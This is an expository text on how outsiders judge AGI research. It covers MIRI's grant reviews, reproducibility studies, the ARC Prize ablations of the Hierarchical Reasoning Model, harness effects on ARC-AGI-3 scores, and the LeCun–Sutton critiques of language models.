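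Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. The review did not persuade most of Open Philanthropy's advisers, and Open Philanthropy itself remained sceptical, but it became more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement.

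A single favourable review is hard to interpret unless we know how many people the funder asked. If each of ten experts has a 10% chance of being excited by a mediocre result, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked, or name the reviewer. But it was looking for evidence of a small chance of great value, so one well-qualified enthusiast can reasonably count for more than several people who are merely unimpressed.

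### Should a reviewer work nearby?

Open Philanthropy relied on advisers who knew the subject but had rival ideas, and on professors who had no stake in it but often did not see the point of the research. Two studies of medical and scientific funding have examined the choice between these two kinds of adviser, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The bias favoured those projects, according to an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013). The benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias, so an agency that insisted on impartial reviewers might choose worse research.

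Li's method compares applicants whose work is close to a permanent committee member's with equally good applicants whose work is close to a temporary member's. Permanent members have more influence, so if members favour work close to their own, the first group should do better. This works only if the two kinds of member are otherwise similar. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares their publications and citations, and a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that their records are identical. With so many reviewers, though, the test can detect differences too small to matter.

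In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university as an experiment. They assigned proposals to evaluators at random, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to very novel ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), which seems to report the same experiment, describes the review as blinded, meaning that it hid the applicants' names.

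Both results can be true because closeness may affect a score in two ways. An expert may notice more weaknesses in a proposal than an outsider would, which lowers her score, but she may also raise it because the grant would help her field or because she respects the applicant. Her score ends up higher or lower than the outsider's depending on which effect is larger. The reviewers in Li's study were dividing a real budget between fields and knew whose work they were judging, so they could have had both reasons for favour. Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names, which removed the second reason. The studies also measured different things, since Li looked for favour among applications of similar quality, while Boudreau and colleagues compared the scores themselves. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it on the other's reviewers.

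The reviews of MIRI's papers fit both patterns. The reviewer whose work was closest to the paper on delays found the most faults in it, while the specialist who read the paper on reflection wanted more of that work funded. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" who worked in a nearby field was enthusiastic about the general area but not about MIRI's questions. There were too few reviewers to separate the effect of their closeness to the subject from the quality of the papers. The reviewers at the National Institutes of Health also broadly agreed on what good medical research looks like, whereas MIRI and its reviewers had no such shared standard for MIRI's work. Li's result therefore gives only limited support for choosing insiders to judge an unfamiliar theory.

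A funder that relies on insiders can also discourage newcomers. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Li's study, Li worries that students from outside the usual networks may decide not to enter a "clubby" field.

### Afterwards

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI without ever being convinced by its research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, which brought the total for the three grants to about $6.9 million. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before. The review had made its doubts more precise, but the amount it gave depended mostly on how it valued a small chance of a large benefit.

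MIRI continued to work on Agent Foundations after the reviews. Before they were complete, it had also announced a second agenda, based on machine learning. In 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on the reviewed papers, gave a new account of Agent Foundations called "Embedded Agency". Most of the earlier researchers have since left, and the institute now works mainly on communications and technical AI governance.

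The advisers were right about the direction of AI. The leading systems are large neural networks, and nobody seems to have used logical induction to build one or make one safer. Soares hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but so far it does not seem to have done so. He also believed that such systems would be very hard to make safe without understanding how they reason, and the success of deep learning does not contradict that. If he was right, developers have built the kind of AI he feared before MIRI's mathematics was ready to help.

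## Reproducing another team's method, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Open Philanthropy's reviewers could judge MIRI's theorems by reading them. To check the results of most machine learning papers, an outsider has to run the method, using either the original code or a new program written from the paper's description. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years writing such programs, and his records give some idea of how much work this takes.

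### Raff's 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. Many of these attempts were for a software library he was building. He left out any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted an attempt as a success if his own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. He allowed some latitude on speed, so a method claimed to be 700 times faster than its rivals could pass at 300 times. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

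The 93 failures are harder to interpret. Raff did not record a reason for each one, but he recalled some common faults: ambiguous notation, a missing step, mathematics that the reader had to derive, and "minor" settings that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the published results were false.

Readability was the strongest predictor of success, and Raff reproduced every paper he rated "excellent". But he based the rating on how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program, from once for "excellent" to six or more times for "low". The rating therefore partly measures the difficulty it is meant to predict, and a team cannot know it before trying to reproduce the paper. Among the more objective features, fully stated settings, more tables and fewer equations per page helped. Whether the authors had released their code made no clear difference. Raff never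 reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one.

He also wrote to the authors of 50 papers with questions. The last row of the table follows from his totals.

| | Papers | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Raff did not contact them | 205 | 139 | 68% |

The difference is large, though the replies themselves probably do not explain all of it. A reply may have encouraged Raff to keep going, and authors with sound methods may be more willing to answer. An AGI team that wants to rebuild a rival's system may need the rival's help, which the rival has little reason to give if the result could be embarrassing.

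Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, worked out how long 90 of the successful attempts had taken. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 because a few papers took years, and the longest took 4.5 years. These are calendar days from start to finish. Raff often put a paper aside or worked on several at once, so nobody can convert his figures into person-months and use them as *C* in the evaluation rule.

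Raff made all the attempts himself, on papers that interested him. He pointed out that a better study, with 125 people each spending eight years as he had, would take a thousand person-years. The methods were also small. He rated a method as highly difficult if it took more than 1,500 lines of code, and a complete cognitive architecture is likely to need many times that.

Reproducing a result does not show that the authors have explained it correctly. Raff describes a 2019 study in which Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 papers that used neural networks to recommend products. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, and in six of those a properly tuned older method did better. The published numbers were right, but the new networks had not produced any real progress.

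### Handing the work to AI agents

Reproducing another team's method would take much less human effort if AI agents could do it reliably. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PaperBench* by asking agents to reproduce 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agents had to understand each paper, write the code from scratch and run the experiments.

To grade the attempts, Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small tasks, an average of 416 per paper. A grader passes or fails each task, and the score is a weighted average of these grades. Suppose half the weight for a paper is on coding the method and half is on matching the results. An agent that passes 80% of the coding tasks and 10% of the results tasks scores 45%, although it has reproduced hardly any of the findings.

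The best agent, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On a subset of the papers, none of the models did better than people with doctorates in machine learning. The full test was also slow and expensive, so Starace and colleagues offered a lighter version in which the grader reads the code without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small part of this lighter version, with a language model as the grader. That saves money, but code that nobody has run is not a reproduction by Raff's standard.

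Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so 21% is a poor guide to what they can do now. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, and answering a research question is harder than repeating a published experiment. Still, they suggest that agents have reduced the work of writing and running code more than the work of judging the results, which still took people who knew the subject.

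### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a system that was much easier to check than most. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Guan Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described a brain-inspired neural network and released its code. (Guan Wang, Sapient's founder, is not the Pei Wang who designed NARS.) The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a large language model.

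Guan Wang and his colleagues based HRM on a theory of how the brain reasons. Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps in words. Wang and his colleagues called this "a crutch", since the brain can think at length without constantly translating its thoughts into language. They also noted that some brain areas work slowly and guide others that process details quickly. HRM therefore has a slow, high-level module (H) and a fast, low-level module (L). Both are Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, with the same structure and size.

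Let *x* be the puzzle in numerical form, and let *h* and *l* be the current states of the two modules. HRM works as follows:

1. L updates its state several times. Each new *l* depends on the previous *l*, on *h* and on *x*.
2. H then updates its state once. The new *h* depends on the previous *h* and on the final *l*.
3. After a fixed number of these cycles, HRM reads its answer from *h*.

With two cycles of two fast steps each, the order is L, L, H, L, L, H. Networks that feed their output back into themselves tend to settle into a stable state early, after which further steps change very little. The slow updates in HRM are meant to prevent this. Each update of H changes the input to L, so L's state starts changing again.

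All of this is a single pass. HRM can refine its answer by making further passes, each starting from the states in which the last one ended. During training, the program compares the answer after every pass with the correct one and adjusts the parameters before the next pass. HRM also learns to estimate whether to stop or continue. ARC Prize, the organisation that later tested HRM, called these repeated passes the outer loop.

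Guan Wang and his colleagues used a shortcut in training. To calculate exactly how to adjust the parameters, a program would normally have to trace the error back through every step and store all the intermediate states. HRM uses only the last step of each module. This is a reasonable approximation if the states have settled. In a version with a single number for the state, suppose a small change before a step produces *j* times as large a change after it. The exact adjustment is then the one-step adjustment multiplied by

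1 / (1 − *j*) = 1 + *j* + *j*² + *j*³ + …

and the shortcut keeps only the 1. If *j* is 0.1, the exact factor is 1.11 and the shortcut is nearly right. If *j* is 0.5, the factor is 2, so the adjustment is only half as large as it should be.

HRM's result on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC puzzles, attracted the most attention. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. Guan Wang and his colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, where the language models solved none, HRM solved 55% after training on 1,000 examples and nearly all after training on about 3.8 million. In its press release, Sapient Intelligence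 (2025) quoted Wang as saying that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

As further evidence for the theory, he and his colleagues compared HRM with the brain of a mouse. They used the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a module's activity varies. After training on Sudoku, it was about 90 for H and 30 for L. H's value was 2.98 times L's, which they said closely matched a ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse's cortex, although 2.98 is about a third larger. The two modules had almost equal values before training, so the difference developed as HRM learned. But as they acknowledged, the evidence is only a correlation. To find out whether HRM needed the hierarchy, somebody had to test the model without it.

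### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize maintains the ARC puzzles and keeps some of them hidden to verify scores. On 15 August 2025, about ten weeks after Sapient's paper, it published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 41% in the original claim, by ARC Prize's figure. A system with a long-run success rate of 41% would solve 32 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the drop probably wasn't just bad luck. But nobody had matched the hidden puzzles to the public ones for difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10% or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public set, and it called 32% impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, while Sapient's press release had claimed 5%.

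Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at another AI laboratory, Ndea, then led a series of ablations on the public puzzles, changing one part of HRM at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 percentage points |
| Allow two passes instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
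| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

The variants in the last row are copies of a task that the program has rotated, flipped or recoloured. HRM solves many variants of each task, reverses the changes in its answers and submits the two most common results.

The first row differs greatly from Sapient's own comparison, in which HRM more than doubled a Transformer's score. This is probably because Guan Wang and his colleagues credited the improvement to the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop together, whereas Schürholt kept the outer loop and replaced only the network inside it, which left a gap of about five points. Extra passes alone could double the score, so the outer loop explains Sapient's result much better than the hierarchy does.

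Even the five points may overstate the benefit of the hierarchy. Schürholt had not tuned the Transformer's settings, and HRM used more computing power than a Transformer with the same number of parameters. With a single pass, the two did equally well. He also varied the number of fast and slow steps from the original two of each, and every change lowered the score. If HRM's ability came from slow planning and fast detailed work, one would expect giving L more steps between plans to help.

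The outer loop mainly improves training, so it does not quite support the idea of a machine that thinks for longer about hard problems either. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. Extra passes at test time helped much less. Letting the model learn when to stop added only a few points over always making 16 passes.

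Schürholt also looked at how HRM learns a puzzle's rule. A person infers the rule from the example pairs, but HRM receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and has to learn what each label means from the example pairs during training. The training data never includes the test answers, so this isn't cheating, but HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it has not met in training. ARC Prize therefore considered HRM fundamentally similar to an earlier system by Liao and Gu, which trains from scratch on the examples in each puzzle and scores 21%. It predicted that HRM would score about the same if it trained on one puzzle at a time, but did not have time to test this. The comparison may be a little too strong, because HRM's score fell by ten points, or a quarter, when the 560 other tasks were removed, so it did learn something from them.

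Guan Wang and his colleagues answered ARC Prize's questions during the work. They said that, in their comparisons, showing HRM the examples directly worked well with larger collections of puzzles, but labels did significantly better with as few puzzles as ARC provides. ARC Prize did not test this claim, which is a reasonable defence of the labels but does not affect the finding about the hierarchy. ARC Prize tested only ARC puzzles, so the hierarchy could still matter more for Sudoku or mazes.

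### Who changed course

Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes a later language model, with a billion parameters, that keeps the hierarchy of a slow module and a fast one. The company may have evidence that the design helps with language, or it may simply have more invested in the design than anyone else.

Other researchers dropped HRM's hierarchy and kept its loop. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) from HRM's ideas, using a single network that repeatedly improves both an answer and a separate internal state. TRM has only 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave her paper its $50,000 first prize for 2025. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the year's defining theme as the "refinement loop", in which a program repeatedly improves its solution using feedback.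 HRM's most useful contribution was thus the loop, which Sapient had said relatively little about.

A separate check soon supported the ablations. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found that HRM performed about as well with only its L module, and that the learned decision to stop did not help when the model was answering. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) later examined the assumption behind the training shortcut and reports that HRM's states do not always settle as assumed. They can also settle on a wrong solution, because HRM tends to keep the first stable state it reaches. Unlike most evaluations, the study also uses its diagnosis to build an improved version of the model.

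In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues asked the same question about TRM, namely how much of its score comes from the network's design, how much from extra computation at test time and how much from information specific to each task. Meanwhile, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), published more than a year after the ablations, still gives the original explanation for HRM's strong results, attributing them to the model's hierarchical nature.

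### Why this check was quick

ARC Prize verified two scores and found out which parts of HRM mattered in ten weeks, which is not far from Raff's median of 53.5 days for a single method. It could do this because it had Sapient's code. Cooper and colleagues had to rewrite Soar before they could experiment with its memory, whereas Schürholt only had to make small changes to a program that already worked.

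HRM was also cheap to run. The ARC-AGI-1 test took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, including training, and the ARC-AGI-2 test cost $201. ARC Prize considers a specialised system like HRM for verification only if it is open source, costs less than $10,000 to run and finishes in under 12 hours. The ARC-AGI-2 test took 12 hours and 35 minutes, but ARC Prize accepted the result because the overrun came mostly from optional steps it had added. An unfinished design such as OpenCogPrime could not meet these conditions, and neither could Cyc, whose full knowledge base belongs to Cycorp.

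The hidden puzzles mattered because Sapient could not have trained on them, even by accident. The testers also had little to gain from a particular result. ARC Prize did not own HRM or a direct competitor. It has an interest in the standing of its own puzzles, and Schürholt worked for a laboratory with its own research, but the testers published their code, so anyone who suspected bias could repeat the experiments.

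This arrangement also avoided the public-good problem. Posts about HRM on X had over four million views, so many people wanted a reliable answer, and ARC Prize supplied one because its stated mission is to drive open progress towards AGI. It would have had less reason to spend ten weeks on most AGI projects, which few people have heard of.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize cannot take apart a model like GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not release it. Outsiders can change only the setup around the model, but that alone greatly changes its score.

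ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

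Bigio and Sanders wrote a harness that, like OpenAI's own products, kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. Bigio and Sanders have an interest in higher scores for OpenAI's models, but their explanation is specific and others can test it on those games.

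By September, ARC Prize was using two harnesses of its own. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following results on the hidden games for different amounts of reasoning.

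| Reasoning effort | Standard (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with no extra reasoning, it scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, and the run cost less. Someone who saw only the two best scores could easily think they came from different generations of model.

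Many reports made a mistake of this kind when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra improved on Sol by 55 points, a very large gain. The other 37 points of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

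There are reasonable arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and a common interface lets people compare companies. OpenAI can reply that its models learned to work with their past reasoning available, so removing it tests them in conditions nobody would use them in. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels, which is a sensible response to a dispute about what the test should measure.

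The problem is worse for teams with different designs. A common harness suits some designs better than others, as Wang's objection to common tests implies. NARS, for example, has its own way of deciding what to remember and forget, so a harness that limited it to written notes would disable part of the theory under test. But if each team uses its own harness, a high score may be due to the harness.

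The best available remedy is to change one thing at a time, as Schürholt did with HRM. With two models and two harnesses, that requires four scores, one for each combination.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Because that score is missing, nobody can tell how far Astra is ahead of Sol when both can use their past reasoning. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's harness suggests that the lead is still large, but that figure comes from the public games, on which Sol also scored higher with the official harness. Testing ten rival systems, each with its own harness, in every combination would produce 100 scores, and somebody would have to adapt each system to nine harnesses it wasn't designed for.

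## World models against language models

Changing the harness can raise a language model's score, but it cannot show whether a language model is the right kind of system to build. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think it is the wrong kind. Both have won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and have recently started companies to build something else. Few earlier critics of a dominant programme were as well known or had as many resources, so neglect explains this dispute poorly.

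### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines with millions of practice trials still drive less reliably. He suggests that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model of how the world works. She knows, without having to try it, that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast.

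LeCun calls his work a position paper and says almost all its ideas are old. His main contribution is a way to fit them together.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what could happen next |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for "discomfort", using a fixed part and a learned part |
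| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions |
| Short-term memory | Keeps past, present and predicted states, with their costs |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task at hand |

Suppose a car controlled by such a system approaches a bend, and the actor considers three speeds. The costs are invented.

| Speed | Prediction | Cost of delay | Cost of damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
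| 40 km/h | Safe | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 60 km/h | Safe | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 80 km/h | Skid | 3 | 50 | 53 |

The system chooses 60 km/h. It carries out only the first step of its plan, checks the world again and makes a new plan, a method that control engineers have used for decades. A real car has far too many possible actions to list, so LeCun wants the modules to be differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. The program can then improve the plan a little at a time.

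### Leaving out the leaves

Training the world model is the hard part, because video is full of details that nobody can predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf beside the road. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to move left or right, so that the two pixels a model has to predict will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The guess with the smallest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which makes both pixels grey and never occurs. Early video prediction systems did produce blurred pictures.

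LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the next piece of video instead of its pixels. Let *x* be one piece of video and *y* the next. One network, an encoder, turns *x* into a list of numbers *s*ₓ, and another turns *y* into *s*ᵧ. A predictor *P* then estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ and an extra variable *z*, which stands for whatever *x* does not reveal. In the simplest version, training reduces the error

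‖*s*ᵧ − *P*(*s*ₓ, *z*)‖².

The encoder can leave out the leaf, so the predictor does not have to guess where it will go. If the other car may turn either way, different values of *z* can produce a prediction for each direction.

But the encoders could also leave out everything and always produce zeros, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. Training therefore has to maximize the information in *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ while minimizing the information in *z*. One method requires each number in a summary to vary by at least a set amount across examples and makes the numbers as independent of one another as possible.

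LeCun also wants to stack JEPAs, so that higher ones make less detailed predictions over longer periods. Someone watching a cook make crêpes can predict that he will mix flour, milk and eggs and then fry the batter, but can predict the exact path of his hands only a moment ahead. A system with such a hierarchy could plan the recipe first and the hand movements later.

LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" module of his design because it has to divide a complicated task into subgoals, and he does not know how it could learn to do this. He also leaves open whether anyone can train a stack of JEPAs from video. As with OpenCogPrime, then, a disappointing result from part of the design would not refute the whole.

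### What language models do instead

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training raises the probability *p* of the token that actually came next by reducing the loss, −ln *p*, which is 1.39 for *p* = 0.25 and 0.69 for *p* = 0.5. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

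In 2022 LeCun gave two reasons why making such models larger would not be enough. The first was that listing a probability for every possibility works for words but not for video. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. However, a language model doesn't list every possible sentence either. It produces one token at a time, and a video model can likewise produce a picture piece by piece. This answers the objection that the approach cannot work, but LeCun can still argue that it is wasteful, because the model has to predict details such as the leaves.

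His second reason was that these models can reason only in very limited ways and that it is "essentially impossible" to give them a new goal while they run. This is much less convincing now that people routinely give goals to agents built from language models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, even with the less favourable harness, though it had to discover each game's goal for itself. LeCun's objection about continuous video is harder to test with turn-based games.

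### Learning from consequences

Sutton's main complaint is that language models learn from what people have said and not from the results of the models' own actions. He explained it in September 2025 to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the case for language models (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). For Sutton, an agent receives a stream of sensations and rewards, and learns to choose actions that increase the rewards. When it predicts what an action will do, it can check the prediction against what happens. A language model's action is to produce the next token, and in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say.

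Rewards can come long after the actions that earned them, and Sutton's best-known method, temporal difference learning, deals with this. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of how well things will turn out. After each step it calculates

*δ* = reward + *V*(new state) − *V*(old state),

and strengthens the action if *δ* is positive. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, takes a piece, and now estimates 60%. It has not won anything yet, but *δ* is 0.1, so it can learn from the move immediately. Sutton thinks that a person building a company over ten years learns from early progress in a similar way.

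LeCun and Sutton also disagree with each other. A section of LeCun's 2022 paper, headed "Reward is not enough", responds to "Reward is enough", which Sutton co-wrote. LeCun argues that a reward is a single number and carries so little information that a system relying on it needs an enormous number of trials. But their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Sutton told Patel that an agent would learn its model of the world from all its sensations, with reward as a "small, crucial part", and LeCun says that reward would play a "relatively minor role".

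LeCun and Sutton differ more over when the learning should happen. LeCun wants a system to learn mostly by watching, because real-world experiments are expensive and dangerous, while Sutton wants one that keeps learning from its own actions for as long as it runs. Sutton is fairly optimistic that someone will manage this. IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview in Japanese, gives his odds of human-level AI as one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen.

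### Dismissals and the best replies

Sutton warned Patel at the start that the two views "can easily get separated and lose the ability to talk to each other". Within minutes they disagreed about the term "world model". Patel said language models had the best world models in AI, because predicting so much text requires knowledge of the world. Sutton said language models could predict what a person would say but not what would happen. LeCun himself called the term a "buzzword", according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). He uses it to mean something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

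The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun telling Wired that language models are good at writing code and will become more useful, "but it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Patel's best reply was that a language model can be one part of a larger system, the starting point from which an agent learns by experience. A program that solves a hard problem once in a billion random attempts would almost never earn a reward to learn from, while a language model that solves it 5% of the time would earn one in about every twenty attempts.

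Sutton replied by citing the history of AI, as he had in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then move to experience, but said that this had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that this was because researchers became attached to the knowledge. His best example is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had used them.

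In a July 2026 speech, described by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父*, Sutton cited the mathematics program AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience. AlphaProof did learn by attempting proofs and having them checked, but its developers at Google DeepMind started from a language model already trained on text, so the program supports Patel's view at least as well as Sutton's.

Some people who have worked on language models are just as dismissive of them. Louis Castricato had studied them for more than seven years when he quit his studies at Brown University and started Overworld, a world-model company. He told AP that fundamental research on language models was basically over: "Now it's just applications." But he said this before Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same ARC-AGI-3 harness. That gain may have come from more training rather than a new idea, but it would still be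 surprising if only applications were left.

Patel was also dismissive of Sutton's distinction between training data and experience, calling it "more of a semantic distinction" and pointing out that children go to school. The best reply is that the distinction has practical effects. A new employee who finds that a client hates long emails remembers it. A typical language model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it needs the fact again in its instructions or notes. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance, because the world is far larger than any agent. Patel accepted that AI would need to keep learning, so he and Sutton disagree about whether developers can add this ability to a language model or have to start again.

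Patel also mentioned that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by observing it. The distinction is fair, but it weakens his claim that language models have no goals, and he conceded that in mathematics they are "in some way given that goal to find the proof".

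Another of Sutton's objections applies to LeCun as much as to the language model companies. He said that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, finds a solution that fits the examples it has seen but does nothing to favour one that also works on new cases. JEPAs are also neural networks trained by gradient descent, so if Sutton is right, replacing text with video will not solve this problem.

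### What AMI Labs has raised and published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, almost twice what its founders had planned, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI Labs then had no product or research result in its own name.

Its scientific case therefore rested on earlier work. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that interprets images and produces text. According to LeMagIT, it matched the best models of about 2 billion parameters on tests of visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that produce words. This is good evidence that predicting abstract summaries can reduce computation, but much weaker evidence for LeCun's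 larger claims, because understanding images does not require the planning, the cost module or the configurator.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new preprints from LeCun's circle "prove the JEPA target" and also show that current models remain brittle. "Prove" is too strong for unreviewed papers by people close to the project, and the models' brittleness suggests that much work remains.

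In 2022 Meta published LeCun's ideas early, hoping to start discussion and collaboration. AMI is less open. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that at a 2026 conference panel on world models, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company would talk about its work when it was ready. Alex de Vigan, whose company supplies data to world-model developers, did not know which projects they were using it for. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that companies are secretive because competitors could copy them if they revealed their intended markets too soon. AMI could publish its science without revealing its markets, but until it describes its system, outsiders cannot evaluate it.

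Sutton's company is newer still. In July 2026, he left Keen Technologies, an AGI company founded by the game developer John Carmack (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his former student Khurram Javed then launched Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton considers present deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Keen shares his low opinion of language models and also relies on reinforcement learning, but he told reporters that he and Javed wanted "a slightly different path" (The Indian Express, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s*).

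### Two curves that cross

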